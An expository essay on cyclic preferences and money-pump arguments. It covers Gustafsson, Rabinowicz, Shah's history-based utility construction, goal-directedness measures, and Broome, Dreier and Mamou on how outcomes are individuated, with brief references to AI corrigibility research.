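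But the more of the past an outcome includes, the harder it is to build a pump. Even if the dean returns the original contract, the academic will still have been asked for a bribe. For the pump to work, the academic must end up with something just like what he could have kept, only worse. If he cares about how he got the contract, the full professorship at the end may differ from the one at the start in more than its price. A commenter on *a confusion about preference orderings* who defends money pumps grants that the argument rests on a substantive assumption that past trades don't affect which trades the agent wants now.

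The 1955 paper already contained a version of this defense. Davidson and colleagues considered the objection that someone's preferences might form a circle only because they changed over time. They answered that an option now is a different alternative from the same option later, so preferring x-now to y, y to z, and z to x-later breaks no rule. Mr. S. could similarly say that the job he had before he met the department head is a different alternative from the same job if he gets it back afterwards. To call his choices irrational, we have to treat them as evidence of a lasting disposition. Davidson and colleagues do so, though they would reconsider their verdict if he had changed his mind about the full and assistant professorships while choosing.

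Gustafsson blocks this escape by restricting what a rational agent may care about. He argues that any reasons the second academic had at meeting 1 for his plan no longer apply at meeting 3, and that having made a plan gives him no reason to follow it. Gustafsson takes the same view of a strong dislike of falling for money pumps. Once it is too late to keep the contract for free, the lost opportunity is a sunk cost, and it is irrational to care about it for its own sake.

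At the first meeting, however, nothing seems to be sunk yet, so an academic who hates being pumped could refuse to pay the $20 for that reason alone. Gustafsson answers that the academic should look ahead. Once he has refused, he can no longer fall for the pump, so his dislike of it won't affect what he does next, and he will take the associate contract at meeting 2. He already knows this at the first meeting, so he should treat the chance of keeping the full professorship for free as lost.

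The argument is ingenious, but not everyone will accept its starting point. Many people think it matters whether they keep their resolutions or let a corrupt dean profit from them. Gustafsson acknowledges that he departs from a purely formal theory of rationality, which would place no limits on what an agent may care about. So against an agent that cares about its own past choices, the argument has to show that the agent cares about the wrong things, not just that it is inconsistent.

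### What the loss is supposed to show

If the bribes were the only problem with cyclic preferences, such preferences would be dangerous only for people who deal with deans like this one. David Lewis made the same point about *Dutch books*, sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them all. He wrote that few people offer such bets, and you can refuse to do business with those who do. The victim is irrational because he has two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction.

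Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic*, discusses Gustafsson's 2013 attempt to identify the deeper fault in the same way. The dean puts all three contracts on the desk at once and tells Mr. S. to take one. Foresight and resoluteness can't help, because there is only one choice to make. Whichever contract Mr. S. takes, he prefers another, which was the main complaint in the 1955 paper.

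Levy replies that this assumes too much about what Mr. S. wants when he has three options. We know what he prefers when he compares two jobs at a time, but it doesn't follow that he must use the same comparisons to choose among three. He could pick at random, or take into account that he now has a wider choice, and be perfectly satisfied with the result. If so, his pairwise preferences may still be irrational, but the three-offer case doesn't show that they are.

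We also risk arguing in a circle if we call cyclic preferences irrational because they leave an agent preferring something he didn't choose. Someone who defends cyclic preferences already knows they do this, so we would only be repeating the accusation. The money pump is a better argument here because even he agrees that getting the full professorship for free is better than paying $20 for it.

By 2022 Gustafsson was giving exploitation a larger role, partly because ordinary preferences can also force an agent to accept less than it could have had. Suppose someone offers you more and more money in an endless series of trades, but if you never stop, you have to give it all back and pay a penalty. Wherever you stop, you would have done better to stop one step later, but that doesn't make it irrational to prefer more money to less. So *Money-Pump Arguments* treats a missed benefit as a sign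 of irrationality only when you pay an exploiter for something you could have kept.

Arif Ahmed has defended cyclic preferences against this charge with a policy called *self-regulation*. An academic who follows it avoids, roughly, any choice that could lead to an outcome he would have rejected if he had chosen from the whole list at the start. He would never have picked the full professorship minus $20 from a list that included it for free, so he refuses to pay. He may end up as an associate professor, which he likes less than being a full professor with $20 gone, but the dean gets nothing. Gustafsson answers that the proof that the academic ought to pay still applies. Ahmed replies that such an agent, even if irrational, avoids exploitation, which Gustafsson considers beside the point. The policy also doesn't stop every pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* describes a more elaborate one, with two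 slightly worse versions of each option, in which agents with cyclic preferences who follow the policy still pay for something they could have kept for free.

Rabinowicz accepts that a planner with cyclic preferences can be exploited, but doubts that this proves the preferences irrational. He thinks we also have to ask whether the agent has good grounds for them. In one of his examples, which comes from George Schumm, three boxes of Christmas ornaments each contain a red, a blue and a green ball. Suppose you can see only three differences between balls of the same color: the red ball in box 1 is nicer than the one in box 3, the blue ball in box 2 is nicer than the one in box 1, and the green ball in box 3 is nicer than the one in box 2. If you prefer one box to another when it looks better in one color and the same in the others, you prefer 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and 1 to 3.

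This is a better defence than the academic's reasoning about rank and salary, because the rule behind it is hard to reject. But Gustafsson's point about the coffee drinker suggests a reply. The drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, but she can tell the cups apart indirectly, because only the one-lump cup tastes different from a cup with three. You could compare the ornaments in the same way. The red ball in box 1 is visibly nicer than the one in box 3, and the red ball in box 2 isn't, so box 1 must be slightly better than box 2 for red. It is then no longer true that box 2 is better in one color and equal in the rest. You might still prefer box 2 because the difference in blue is bigger, but you would need a more debatable rule to justify that.

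Rabinowicz's other argument is that people can be exploitable without being at fault. Suppose you think there is a one-in-five chance that someone will brainwash you tomorrow into being too skeptical about some claim. You now think that if this happens, the claim will still have a 75% chance of being true, but you will give it only 50%. A bookmaker sells you two bets today:

- For $1, a bet that pays $5 if the brainwashing happens.
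- For $15, a bet that pays $20 if the claim is true, with a full refund if there is no brainwashing.

Both prices are fair by your present beliefs. If there is no brainwashing, you lose the first dollar. If there is, you make $4 on the first bet, but your brainwashed self sells the second bet back for $10, at a loss of $5. You lose a dollar either way, although nothing is wrong with your present beliefs. Foreseeing the loss doesn't help if the bookmaker will make tomorrow's offer whatever you do now and pays you a small bonus for each bet, because refusing today's bets won't stop you from making tomorrow's bad deal.

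Rabinowicz notes that the comparison is imperfect because the academic doesn't expect his preferences to get worse. He therefore adds the example of a married couple who share their property. She prefers y to x and x to z, while he prefers z to y. A trader can give her y for x, then give him z for y, then give her x for z, charging a little each time. The couple end up with x again and less money, though neither of them has a preference cycle. According to Rabinowicz, the academic at different meetings can be like this couple. Each of his decisions is rational given what he can control at the time, but the decisions aren't coordinated.

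Gustafsson answers a similar comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players who each do what is best for themselves end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The players get into trouble because they want different things. The academic wants the same things at all three meetings, and at each one he still knows everything he knew before. He therefore can't blame his loss on a disagreement, as the couple could.

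## A customer who enjoys the waiter's trips: the same loop as a satisfied preference

The academic wastes his money because he only wants a good contract, and he ends up with the one he started with. The same is true of the pizza customer and her slice. *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2021), describes a customer who behaves in much the same way but wants something different. She pays a cent to swap onion for pineapple, a second cent to swap pineapple for mushroom, and a third to swap the mushroom. She doesn't care about toppings but enjoys making the waiter run back and forth to the kitchen, so she gets what she wants for a cent a trip.

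In Byrnes's wording, the last swap takes her back to pineapple, so she would alternate between two toppings. He evidently means her to go round all three, so suppose the last swap gives her back the onion slice. Suppose also that she gains 3 points from each of the waiter's trips, loses 1 point for each cent she pays, and gets no points from the toppings.

| What she does | Slice at the end | Trips | Cents paid | History utility |
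|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses every swap | Onion | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts only the first | Pineapple | 1 | 1 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Accepts all three | Onion | 3 | 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 |

A customer who cared only about her slice and her money would prefer the first row to the last, since both end with onion and the last costs three cents. Byrnes's customer prefers going all the way round to any of the other plans.

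A customer who enjoys the trips can still waste money by her own standards. If the waiter would have made the same trips for free, she has wasted three cents. Her enjoyment gives her a reason to pay only a limited amount, so she should stop if the price rises to four cents a trip.

Byrnes contrasts the customer with an agent that has *preferences over future states*. Such an agent compares courses of action by how the world will be after it finishes acting, or more typically long afterwards. He originally called every other kind of preference "preferences over trajectories", but this confused commenters. One objected that an agent with preferences over trajectories still cares about consequences in the physical world, since the path is itself such a consequence.

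Preferences about the path can be much less frivolous than this customer's. Byrnes is mainly interested in building AI systems that let people switch them off, and he suggests giving such a system a preference for plans in which humans remain in control. A ranking of distant future states can't express this preference, because people would be in control at the end even if the system took control away from them now and gave it back much later.

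### A commuter on the taxi route

Yudkowsky's taxi passenger goes from San Francisco to Berkeley, then to San Jose, then back to San Francisco. A commuter who works in San Francisco, lives in Berkeley and likes to spend weekends in San Jose might take the same three rides between Friday evening and Monday morning.

Suppose he gets 5 points for spending Friday night at home, 8 for a weekend in San Jose, and 6 for being at work on Monday. He gets nothing for being anywhere else at those times, and he loses a point for each ride.

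| Plan from Friday evening | Friday night | Weekend | Monday | Fares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, San Jose, San Francisco | 5 | 8 | 6 | −3 | 16 |
| Stay in San Francisco | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Berkeley until Monday, then San Francisco | 5 | 0 | 6 | −2 | 9 |
| Berkeley, then San Jose for good | 5 | 8 | 0 | −2 | 11 |

The loop beats staying put by 10 points. It also beats stopping in San Jose, even though he has his best time there, because his rewards depend on the day as well as the city. San Jose is the best place for him to be on Saturday but a bad one on Monday, when he has to be at work.

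If the state includes the day of the week, he never returns to the same state, and he doesn't need to care about his route. We can score him by summing rewards for states, and the restaurant customer by summing rewards for moves.

Some people's goals do depend on the path. *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* gives AI researcher Rohin Shah's example of someone who wants to play a great song all the way through. He wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest, because the last note is worth something only if he really did play the others. The same post suggests that people who judge actions by duties or virtues are better described as caring about histories than about states, and that almost everyone does this to some extent.

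### Four passengers in the same taxi

Imagine four people taking the commuter's three rides over the same weekend, at $50 each.

The first likes riding in taxis. The second is the commuter. The third is on a treasure hunt, with one clue in Berkeley, another in San Jose, and a $500 prize for whoever brings both to a desk in San Francisco. If she wins, her loop increases even a final-state utility, since she comes home $350 richer. The fourth has the preference cycle that Yudkowsky describes, cares only about cities and money, and takes each ride without thinking about the next.

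All four look the same in a list of journeys and fares, but an observer able to change the offers could soon tell them apart.

| Passenger | Same fares, but instant arrival in each city | Same rides, Tuesday to Thursday | Same rides, after someone else has won the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes riding | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |
| Commuter | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Treasure hunter | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |
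| Has a preference cycle | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

The treasure hunter wants the loop only as a means to the prize, so she gives it up when it stops being useful or when she finds a cheaper way. The first passenger does not want a shortcut, because it would skip the loop, which is what she pays for.

The commuter differs from someone whose preferences really change. On Wednesday he already wants to be in San Jose on Saturday, and will buy a ticket in advance. His preferences about where to be each day stay the same all week, much as someone who wants to eat before lunch but not after hasn't changed her mind about food.

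Suppose another man thinks on Wednesday that a Saturday in San Jose is a waste of time, but on Saturday he badly wants to go. A trader could buy his ticket cheaply on Wednesday and sell it back to him for more on Saturday. The man is in the same position as the married couple who lost money because they wanted different things. According to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, no coherence theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time. So even this loss doesn't show that his preferences at any one moment are inconsistent.

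Real people are harder to sort than these passengers. If someone says she wants to see friends a certain number of times a week, we could treat the desire as a mistake, as something she wants for its own sake, or as a way to feel less lonely. Dismissing too many desires as mistakes leaves people with hardly any preferences, while accepting them all at face value makes every mood and bad habit a preference. It helps to ask whether the person would like to be rid of the desire. A man who enjoys going round in taxis probably wouldn't, but one who keeps finding himself in taxis and can't say why might.

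### A utility function for any behaviour

The passenger in the last row of the table is the only one of the four who accepts all three offers. This looks like strong evidence of a preference cycle, but she could say that she simply likes going from San Francisco to Berkeley to San Jose and back, by any means and on any day. In 2018 Rohin Shah argued that an answer like this is always available.

His argument uses the idea of a *policy*, a rule that specifies what an agent will do after any history it might experience. Take any policy, however strange, that always picks a definite action. Write h for the history so far and a for the next action, and define

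U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent's total utility is the sum of these amounts over all its steps. It gets 1 for each step on which it follows the policy and 0 for any other step. So if the number of steps is fixed, always following the policy gives the agent more utility than anything else it could do.

The policy for the passenger with cyclic preferences is to take a taxi to the next city on the route. Over three steps, her loop scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If she stays in San Francisco throughout, she scores 0, because the policy at every step is to leave. The fares don't appear in the sum, so the loop would still be best at $5,000 a ride.

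The construction needs a correction if the agent's choices can affect how many steps it gets. Suppose the trip ends, and the scoring with it, as soon as she is back in San Francisco. She could then score more by disobeying the policy and going back a city:

| Step | Follows the policy | Score | Doubles back | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To Berkeley | 1 | To Berkeley | 1 | 1 |
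| 2 | To San Jose | 1 | To San Jose | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | To San Francisco | 1 | To Berkeley | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | – | – | To San Jose | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | – | – | To San Francisco | 1 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 | | 4 | 2 |

By giving up a point at step 3, she gets two more steps where she can obey. A commenter who had worked on an earlier version of the construction pointed out this kind of problem and suggested a fix. Once the agent departs from the policy, it must get 0 at every later step, whatever it does. Doubling back then scores 2, and the simple loop again scores higher. Shah agreed and said he had assumed that the agent's life never ends, in which case either version works.

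*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) uses the earlier version for a different purpose, to show that a reward function could in principle make an AI system behave as its users intend. Let H be the set of all histories in which the system does so. If H isn't empty, we can reward the system every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H, and the best policy will then stay within H. Leike and colleagues don't suggest that this reward would be easy to use, since a system that learns rewards from human feedback might be unable to represent it or might need too much data to learn it.

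The construction suits their purpose because it works for every kind of behaviour, including the behaviour they want. Shah uses the same fact to argue that we learn nothing about a system from being told that it maximises some utility function.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that only twitches. It may be just a random number generator connected to some motors, and it isn't trying to twitch as much as possible. Whatever it does, we can write down a utility function that gives 1 to exactly those movements. If the robot breaks down on Thursday, the function gives 1 to breaking down on Thursday. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) acknowledges that other people had noticed before Shah that any behaviour fits some utility function.

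### What follows from the construction

If we allow any utility function over histories, no single course of behaviour can prove that an agent is incoherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* gives a shorter argument for this. Whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that ranks that history above every other. Shah's version also covers everything the agent would have done if events had gone differently.

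Standard decision theory is about choices between mutually exclusive outcomes, including gambles over them. If the outcomes are whole histories, an agent only ever gets one, so nobody can watch it go back and choose again. In a world without chance, most of the axioms also have nothing to apply to. The only substantial requirement left is that preferences over histories are transitive, and we can meet it by ranking the history that actually happened above all others.

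The construction shows that some utility function fits the behaviour, but not that the agent has that utility function, or any preferences at all. The robot has none in the ordinary sense of the word. The original pizza customer, who wanted a topping and her money, has still wasted a cent, even though someone with different preferences would have been happy to do the same thing.

It also doesn't follow that preference cycles are harmless. If the fourth passenger has one, she has paid $150 for nothing. We can't tell whether she has one from her journeys alone, but we might find out by asking her or, if she were a machine, by knowing how she was built.

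Shah thinks people are likely to build advanced AI systems that have goals, but that this is a prediction about people and their methods, not something a theorem about consistency can prove. Yudkowsky later replied that training would eliminate a preference for pointless loops, which is also a claim about how systems are developed.

### Whether a rule that permits everything is any use

The obvious complaint is that Shah's utility function is useless for predicting what the robot will do next, because we have to know what the robot does before we can write the function down. One commenter called it the Texas sharpshooter utility function, after the man who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes.

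Shah accepts that the result is empty, and says this is his point. The twitching robot also maximises a utility function, so anyone who argues that a very intelligent AI system will be dangerous because it will maximise one needs another premise about what the system cares about.

This seems right, but the extra premise is often easy to supply. A bacterium looking for food has limited energy, and we have good reason to treat energy as something it needs. If it swims in circles without finding anything, we can call that a waste without first ruling out that it enjoys swimming in circles. Shah agrees that we can learn something about particular systems from coherence arguments once we add assumptions like these. He objects to drawing conclusions about an AI system when all we know is that it is intelligent.

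We could also restrict the history utilities we allow, for example by requiring them to depend only on how long the agent spends in each city and how much it pays. This would rule out Shah's construction for the passenger, since she could have spent the same time in each city while taking fewer rides. But it would also rule out the commuter, who cares which days he spends in San Jose, and the musician, who wants to play the notes in order. Any restriction that rules out every pointless loop would probably rule out some reasonable ones too.

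### Watching more choices

An observer who assumes that an agent's rewards depend only on states can learn a lot from its choices in different places. Suppose a traveller can reach either Berkeley or San Jose from two bus stops, for the same fare. It would always choose Berkeley at the first stop and San Jose at the second. Rewards that depend only on which city it is in can't explain both choices, because whichever city is better from the first stop is also better from the second.

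A doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), makes this idea precise by considering the whole set of policies that an agent might treat as equally good, rather than a single policy. Some sets imply incoherent preferences over states, and no reward function over states makes exactly the policies in such a set the best ones. So the alternatives an agent would also accept can show more about its preferences than its behavior alone.

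The result doesn't hold if rewards can depend on the whole history. The traveller could then prefer to visit Berkeley from the first stop and San Jose from the second. Watching the traveller for longer won't help, since Shah's construction already covers what it would do after every possible history.

Offering the same histories in different combinations might help. Suppose an agent chooses between pairs of three complete itineraries: going round the loop for $150, going to San Jose and back for $100, and staying at home. If it picks the loop over staying at home, staying at home over San Jose, and San Jose over the loop, its preferences form a cycle, and no utility function fits them, even one over histories. The agent can avoid the cycle only by insisting that staying at home instead of going to San Jose is a different outcome from staying at home instead of going round the loop. The philosophers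 John Broome and James Dreier have tried to limit this kind of redescription.

### Preferring simple goals

Another approach is to allow any utility function but take it seriously only if it is simple. Shah's function can be enormous for a complicated policy. An agent with three options at each of ten steps could have any of 29,524 histories when it makes a choice, and in the worst case the function has to list the right action for each.

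But a short description isn't enough by itself. The twitching robot may have a very simple policy, such as "twitch every second", and then the matching utility function is simple too. A better test is whether we can predict more by assuming a goal than by describing the behaviour directly. If we know what the commuter values, we can predict that he will stay in San Jose when Monday is a holiday and take the train if the taxis go on strike. We couldn't predict either from a list of his usual rides. The robot's utility function only repeats the list of its twitches.

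Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, turn a related idea into a measurement. They compare two ways in which a policy π might have come about. Someone could have picked it at random from all possible policies, or picked a reward function at random and then found a nearly optimal policy for it. Their measure of goal-directedness is the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random reward function) / P(π | random policy).

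A high value means the policy is much more likely to result from pursuing some reward than from chance. Another version uses a *sparse* reward function, which rewards only some states or moves and gives almost no reward for the rest. This favours policies that look several steps ahead.

They tested the measure in 10,000 small artificial worlds, each with ten states and four actions, where the agent could always stay put. They computed an optimal policy for half of the worlds and used a random one for the other half. They then trained simple classifiers to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful clue was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and tended to keep more states within reach.

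That clue would make a passenger who keeps going round three cities look more purposeful than one who stays at home. This isn't absurd, since Xu and Rivera allow rewards for moves as well as states, and someone who likes taxi rides has a very simple reward function. But we can't use the clue to distinguish her from the passenger with the preference cycle, who also never stops.

Xu and Rivera also trained versions of Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on either one random word fragment in each text or all of them. A classifier could use a model's internal activity to identify how the model had been trained, even on a different set of mathematics problems. The two kinds of training therefore affect internal activity differently, but this is far from showing that one of the models has a goal.

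An earlier measure, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, estimates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". Both measures draw on Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*, which holds that whether a system has goals depends only on how well we can describe it as having them. One difficulty with this view is that how well a description works can depend on who uses it. Many people find it easiest to think of their laptop as wanting something, because they don't know how it works. An engineer who does know can predict it better without assuming any goals.

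A preference for simple goals therefore gives us a reason to reject Shah's utility function for the robot, but not the customer's. "She likes making the waiter run" is a short explanation, and it correctly predicts that she will lose interest if he brings all three slices at once.

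## Rome, home or the mountains: which differences between outcomes may count

If we ask the passenger with the preference cycle why she paid $150 to get back to where she started, she could answer that San Francisco after a round trip isn't the same thing as San Francisco. Like "she likes making the waiter run," this is a simple explanation. Whether it excuses her depends on the *individuation of outcomes*, which is how we decide when two outcomes count as different objects of preference.

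Philosophers have mostly argued about this through a man called Maurice. John Broome introduced him in the book *Weighing Goods* (1991) and returned to him in the essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). Maurice is deciding how to spend some free time:

- If the choice is between home and Rome, he stays at home, because visiting cities bores him.
- If it is between Rome and mountaineering, he goes to Rome, because mountaineering frightens him.
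- If it is between mountaineering and home, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly.

With H for home, R for Rome and M for mountaineering, his preferences are H ≻ R, R ≻ M and M ≻ H, which form a cycle. Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't make him feel like a coward, because he thinks of that choice as cultured (Filipović 2024, *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*).

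The cowardice isn't a feature of his home. It comes in only when he has turned down the mountains to stay there. So we can split "home" in two, writing Hᵣ for staying at home when only Rome was on offer, and Hₘ for staying at home after turning down a mountain trip. His preferences are then

Hᵣ ≻ R ≻ M ≻ Hₘ,

and the cycle has gone. The utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 represent them.

The split also settles what Maurice should do if all three options are open. Staying at home would then mean turning down the mountains, so it is worth 0, and he should go to Rome. Mr. S.'s preferences did not settle which of his three job offers he should take.

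The economist Amartya Sen has a similar example about fruit, which Mamou (2018) retells in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. A guest chooses between two pieces of fruit, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. It would be odd to call the guest irrational, because taking the big apple is rude when the other piece is a small apple but not when it is an orange.

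### A split for every cycle

Filipović's investor, Herb, can use the same defence, but with much less justification. Herb is buying shares in a car company, and his only objective is a higher return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. He just hates the idea of buying Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen and likes it when the alternative is Renault, and he has no theory about the companies behind these feelings.

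Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. He then ranks the first above Renault and Volkswagen and the second below them, which makes his preferences as transitive as Maurice's.

Anyone with cyclic preferences can remove the cycle by redescribing the outcomes. If their preferences are A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A, they can call the first A "A when the alternative is B" and the last one "A when the alternative is C", and count these as different outcomes. If this is always allowed, transitivity rules out no preferences, which Broome calls the problem of emptiness.

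Suppose we split every option according to the alternative it is offered against. Maurice's three options become six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice between two options. Transitivity only constrains preferences that share an item, so "home over Rome" and "Rome over the mountains" have no bearing on home versus the mountains unless Rome is the same outcome in both. After a complete split it never is, so no set of choices between pairs can violate transitivity. Shah's utility function, which rewards an agent for whatever it does, similarly makes any behaviour count as coherent.

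### Broome's rule

Broome uses the problem against a view he associates with David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. A Humean, in Broome's sense, believes that no preference is irrational on its own. An *extreme* Humean accepts no further constraints on preferences, while a *moderate* Humean also believes that some combinations of preferences are irrational. For example, on this view, if you want a certain result and don't care how you get it, you shouldn't prefer an action that brings about a worse one. Your preferences should also be consistent, which includes being transitive. Many decision theorists hold something like the moderate view.

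Broome's rule is that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a *justifier*. His second version lets us divide outcomes as finely as we like but adds *rational requirements of indifference*, under which a rational person must be indifferent between two outcomes that don't differ in a justifier.

Herb is irrational under both versions, assuming that his feelings about the alternatives aren't a justifier. Under the first, the two Fiats are one outcome, so his preferences are cyclic again. Under the second, the Fiats remain separate outcomes but he has to be indifferent between them, which he can't be because he ranks one above Renault and the other below Volkswagen.

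Whether Maurice is irrational depends on whether staying at home really would be cowardly. If it would, then on Filipović's account of Broome, the cowardice makes that outcome worse, and Maurice may treat it as a different outcome. Mamou says instead that Broome's rule makes the two stays at home identical. That would follow only if cowardice gave Maurice no good reason to prefer one to the other, so Filipović's reading seems better.

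The argument against the moderate Humean then runs as follows:

1. If any difference can split an outcome, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices.
2. To stop this, we have to say that rationality forbids a preference between some pairs of outcomes.
3. A Humean believes that rationality never forbids a preference between two outcomes, taken on its own.
4. So a Humean can't stop it, and has to accept every pattern of choices as rational.

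Broome concludes that the moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean."

It is hard to say what counts as a justifier. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but knows that if he stays at home he will watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly for having refused to climb one. For Broome, whether feeling silly makes the evening a different outcome depends on whether it changes how good the evening is. But it is hard to decide that without first deciding whether Maurice can reasonably mind. And if Maurice's feeling silly counts, it isn't clear why Herb's hatred doesn't.

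This doesn't refute Broome, because a rule can have hard cases and still be right about the easy ones. In Broome's place, I would worry more about Filipović's other question, which is what Maurice would gain from obeying the rule. Suppose that under the rule the silliness doesn't count. Maurice still minds it, so to be rational he would have to choose as if he didn't, and spend an evening he likes less.

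### Preferences that no choice could express

James Dreier finds Humeanism very attractive, and in *Rational preference* (1996) he tries to rescue the moderate version. He lets Maurice split his outcomes but asks what else the split commits Maurice to. Four outcomes make six pairs, and Maurice's ranking has to cover all of them.

| Pair | Can someone offer him just these two? | What his ranking requires |
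|---|---|---|
| Hᵣ and R | Yes | Hᵣ over R |
| R and M | Yes | R over M |
| M and Hₘ | Yes | M over Hₘ |
| Hᵣ and M | No | Hᵣ over M |
| R and Hₘ | No | R over Hₘ |
| Hᵣ and Hₘ | No | Hᵣ over Hₘ |

The fourth pair shows the problem, because Maurice can never face a choice between Hᵣ and M. Hᵣ is staying at home when Rome was the only alternative, and once he is offered the mountains, staying at home becomes Hₘ. Dreier calls a preference between two such options *non-practical*.

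Maurice can still imagine the comparison by asking whether he would rather stay at home than go mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. If he would, his preferences are transitive. If he would still rather go mountaineering, he prefers Hᵣ to Rome, Rome to the mountains, and the mountains to Hᵣ. This is still a cycle, so transitivity still rules out some preferences after the split. According to Dreier, Maurice would be irrational if he had never noticed that his choices went in a circle, or if he had noticed but didn't care what he was turning down.

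People can have preferences that they could never act on. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone with a lottery ticket prefers winning to losing, though she can't choose between them. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, and on that definition Maurice has no preference about the fourth pair. Filipović accepts that these non-practical preferences make sense, but objects that they are too easy to have. Herb can say that he prefers Fiat-against-Renault to Volkswagen, and also to Fiat-against-Volkswagen. He then passes Dreier's test, though his choices look as circular as before.

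A moderate Humean has a better answer to Herb than this suggests. Herb's only objective was a higher return, and a Fiat share pays the same whatever he turned down to buy it. If that is all he wants, his preference between the two Fiats conflicts with his own goal, and we can criticise it without judging the goal. If he also cares about the match-ups for their own sake, he has a second, strange objective, and a Humean doesn't object to an objective for being strange.

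Mamou argues against the test using two more travellers. One of them, Mauricette, makes the same choices as Maurice. She picks the mountains over home because she loves skiing, and Rome over the mountains because she loves the city. But she picks home over Rome because going to Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. She would rather ski than stay at home even if Rome had been the only alternative to home, so she fails the test that Maurice passed, although her preferences seem just as reasonable as his.

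The test split the wrong outcome, because for Mauricette Rome is the outcome that changes with the alternative. If we split Rome, she ranks Rome-instead-of-mountains first, then the mountains, then home, then Rome-instead-of-home, and there is no cycle. Mamou's second traveller, Alanis, has Mauricette's reasons but also prefers Hᵣ to the mountains, so she passes Maurice's test even though cowardice has nothing to do with her choices.

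Mamou expects Dreier to reply that we should test every comparison that might matter, and thinks people would then have to do too much before they could call themselves rational. That complaint is fair when there are many options, but with three we only have to ask Alanis which differences she cares about.

### What Maurice would choose and what he values

In *Cyclical Preferences and World Bayesianism*, Sobel (1997) distinguishes two senses of "preference". *Pairwise preferences* are hypothetical choices, such as what Maurice would take if offered home or Rome. Sobel argues that these can form a cycle even when they are rational. Preferences in the ordinary sense compare how much a person actually values things, and these can't form a cycle.

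A formula from Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which Mamou applies to Maurice, helps to show how both claims could be true. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of staying at home is an average of the ways it might turn out, weighted by their probabilities:

V(H) = P(Hᵣ given H) × V(Hᵣ) + P(Hₘ given H) × V(Hₘ).

Suppose Maurice doesn't yet know whether the alternative to home will be Rome or the mountains, and thinks the two kinds of stay equally likely. With the utilities above, home is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5, so he ranks Rome (2) first, home (1.5) second and the mountains (1) last. If he then learns that the alternative is Rome, home is worth 3 and he stays home. If he learns that it is the mountains, home is worth 0 and he goes climbing. He would also choose Rome over the mountains, so his hypothetical choices go in a circle because the alternative determines which kind of stay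 at home he is offered.

Mamou doesn't think the formula settles whether Maurice is rational, since Maurice can still say that plain "home" never described the choice he faced. Mamou answers Broome by saying that decision theory takes a description of the options as given and assumes that the description includes everything the agent cares about. Maurice can offer the description with three outcomes or the one with four, but he can't claim that both are complete. He is irrational if the three-outcome description is complete, but not if the four-outcome one is. Choosing between them is a job for a separate theory of how to describe decisions, so the moderate Humean, whose view applies only once the options have been described, doesn't have to settle it.

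An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows why it matters which differences between outcomes count. A disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that will save 200 of them to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. But most also prefer a one-in-three chance that nobody will die to a programme under which 400 will die. The two programmes have the same result, and so do the two gambles. Calling these preferences inconsistent therefore assumes that people care only about who lives and dies, and not about the difference between being "saved" and "not dying".

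Filipović replies that this moves the problem without solving it. Herb will insist that his match-ups are relevant, and if the agent decides what is relevant, almost any cycle can be explained away. If someone else decides, that person needs a theory of which concerns are reasonable, which is what Broome said we needed.

### Keeping the outcomes coarse

Filipović prefers to treat "home" as a single outcome. On this proposal, an outcome is something a person can choose and get regardless of what else was on offer. Maurice's preferences then form a cycle, and Filipović accepts that such a cycle can be rational when different considerations matter in different comparisons. Maurice could avoid going round in circles by taking the first option he finds acceptable.

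This means giving up transitivity as a universal rule. Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, also argues that transitivity is a constraint only in some cases. But we can accept that an option's value depends on the alternatives without giving up that rule. Handfield argues in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity* that this dependence is at most necessary for intransitivity, not sufficient. In Maurice's four-way ranking, for example, the alternatives matter but transitivity still holds.

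Filipović keeps outcomes coarse partly because a trader can pump Maurice even after the split. Maurice starts with a place on the mountain trip and pays a little to go to Rome instead, then a little more to stay at home. The trader now offers him the mountains again. He can no longer stay at home without being a coward, so he pays a third time and is back on the mountain trip.

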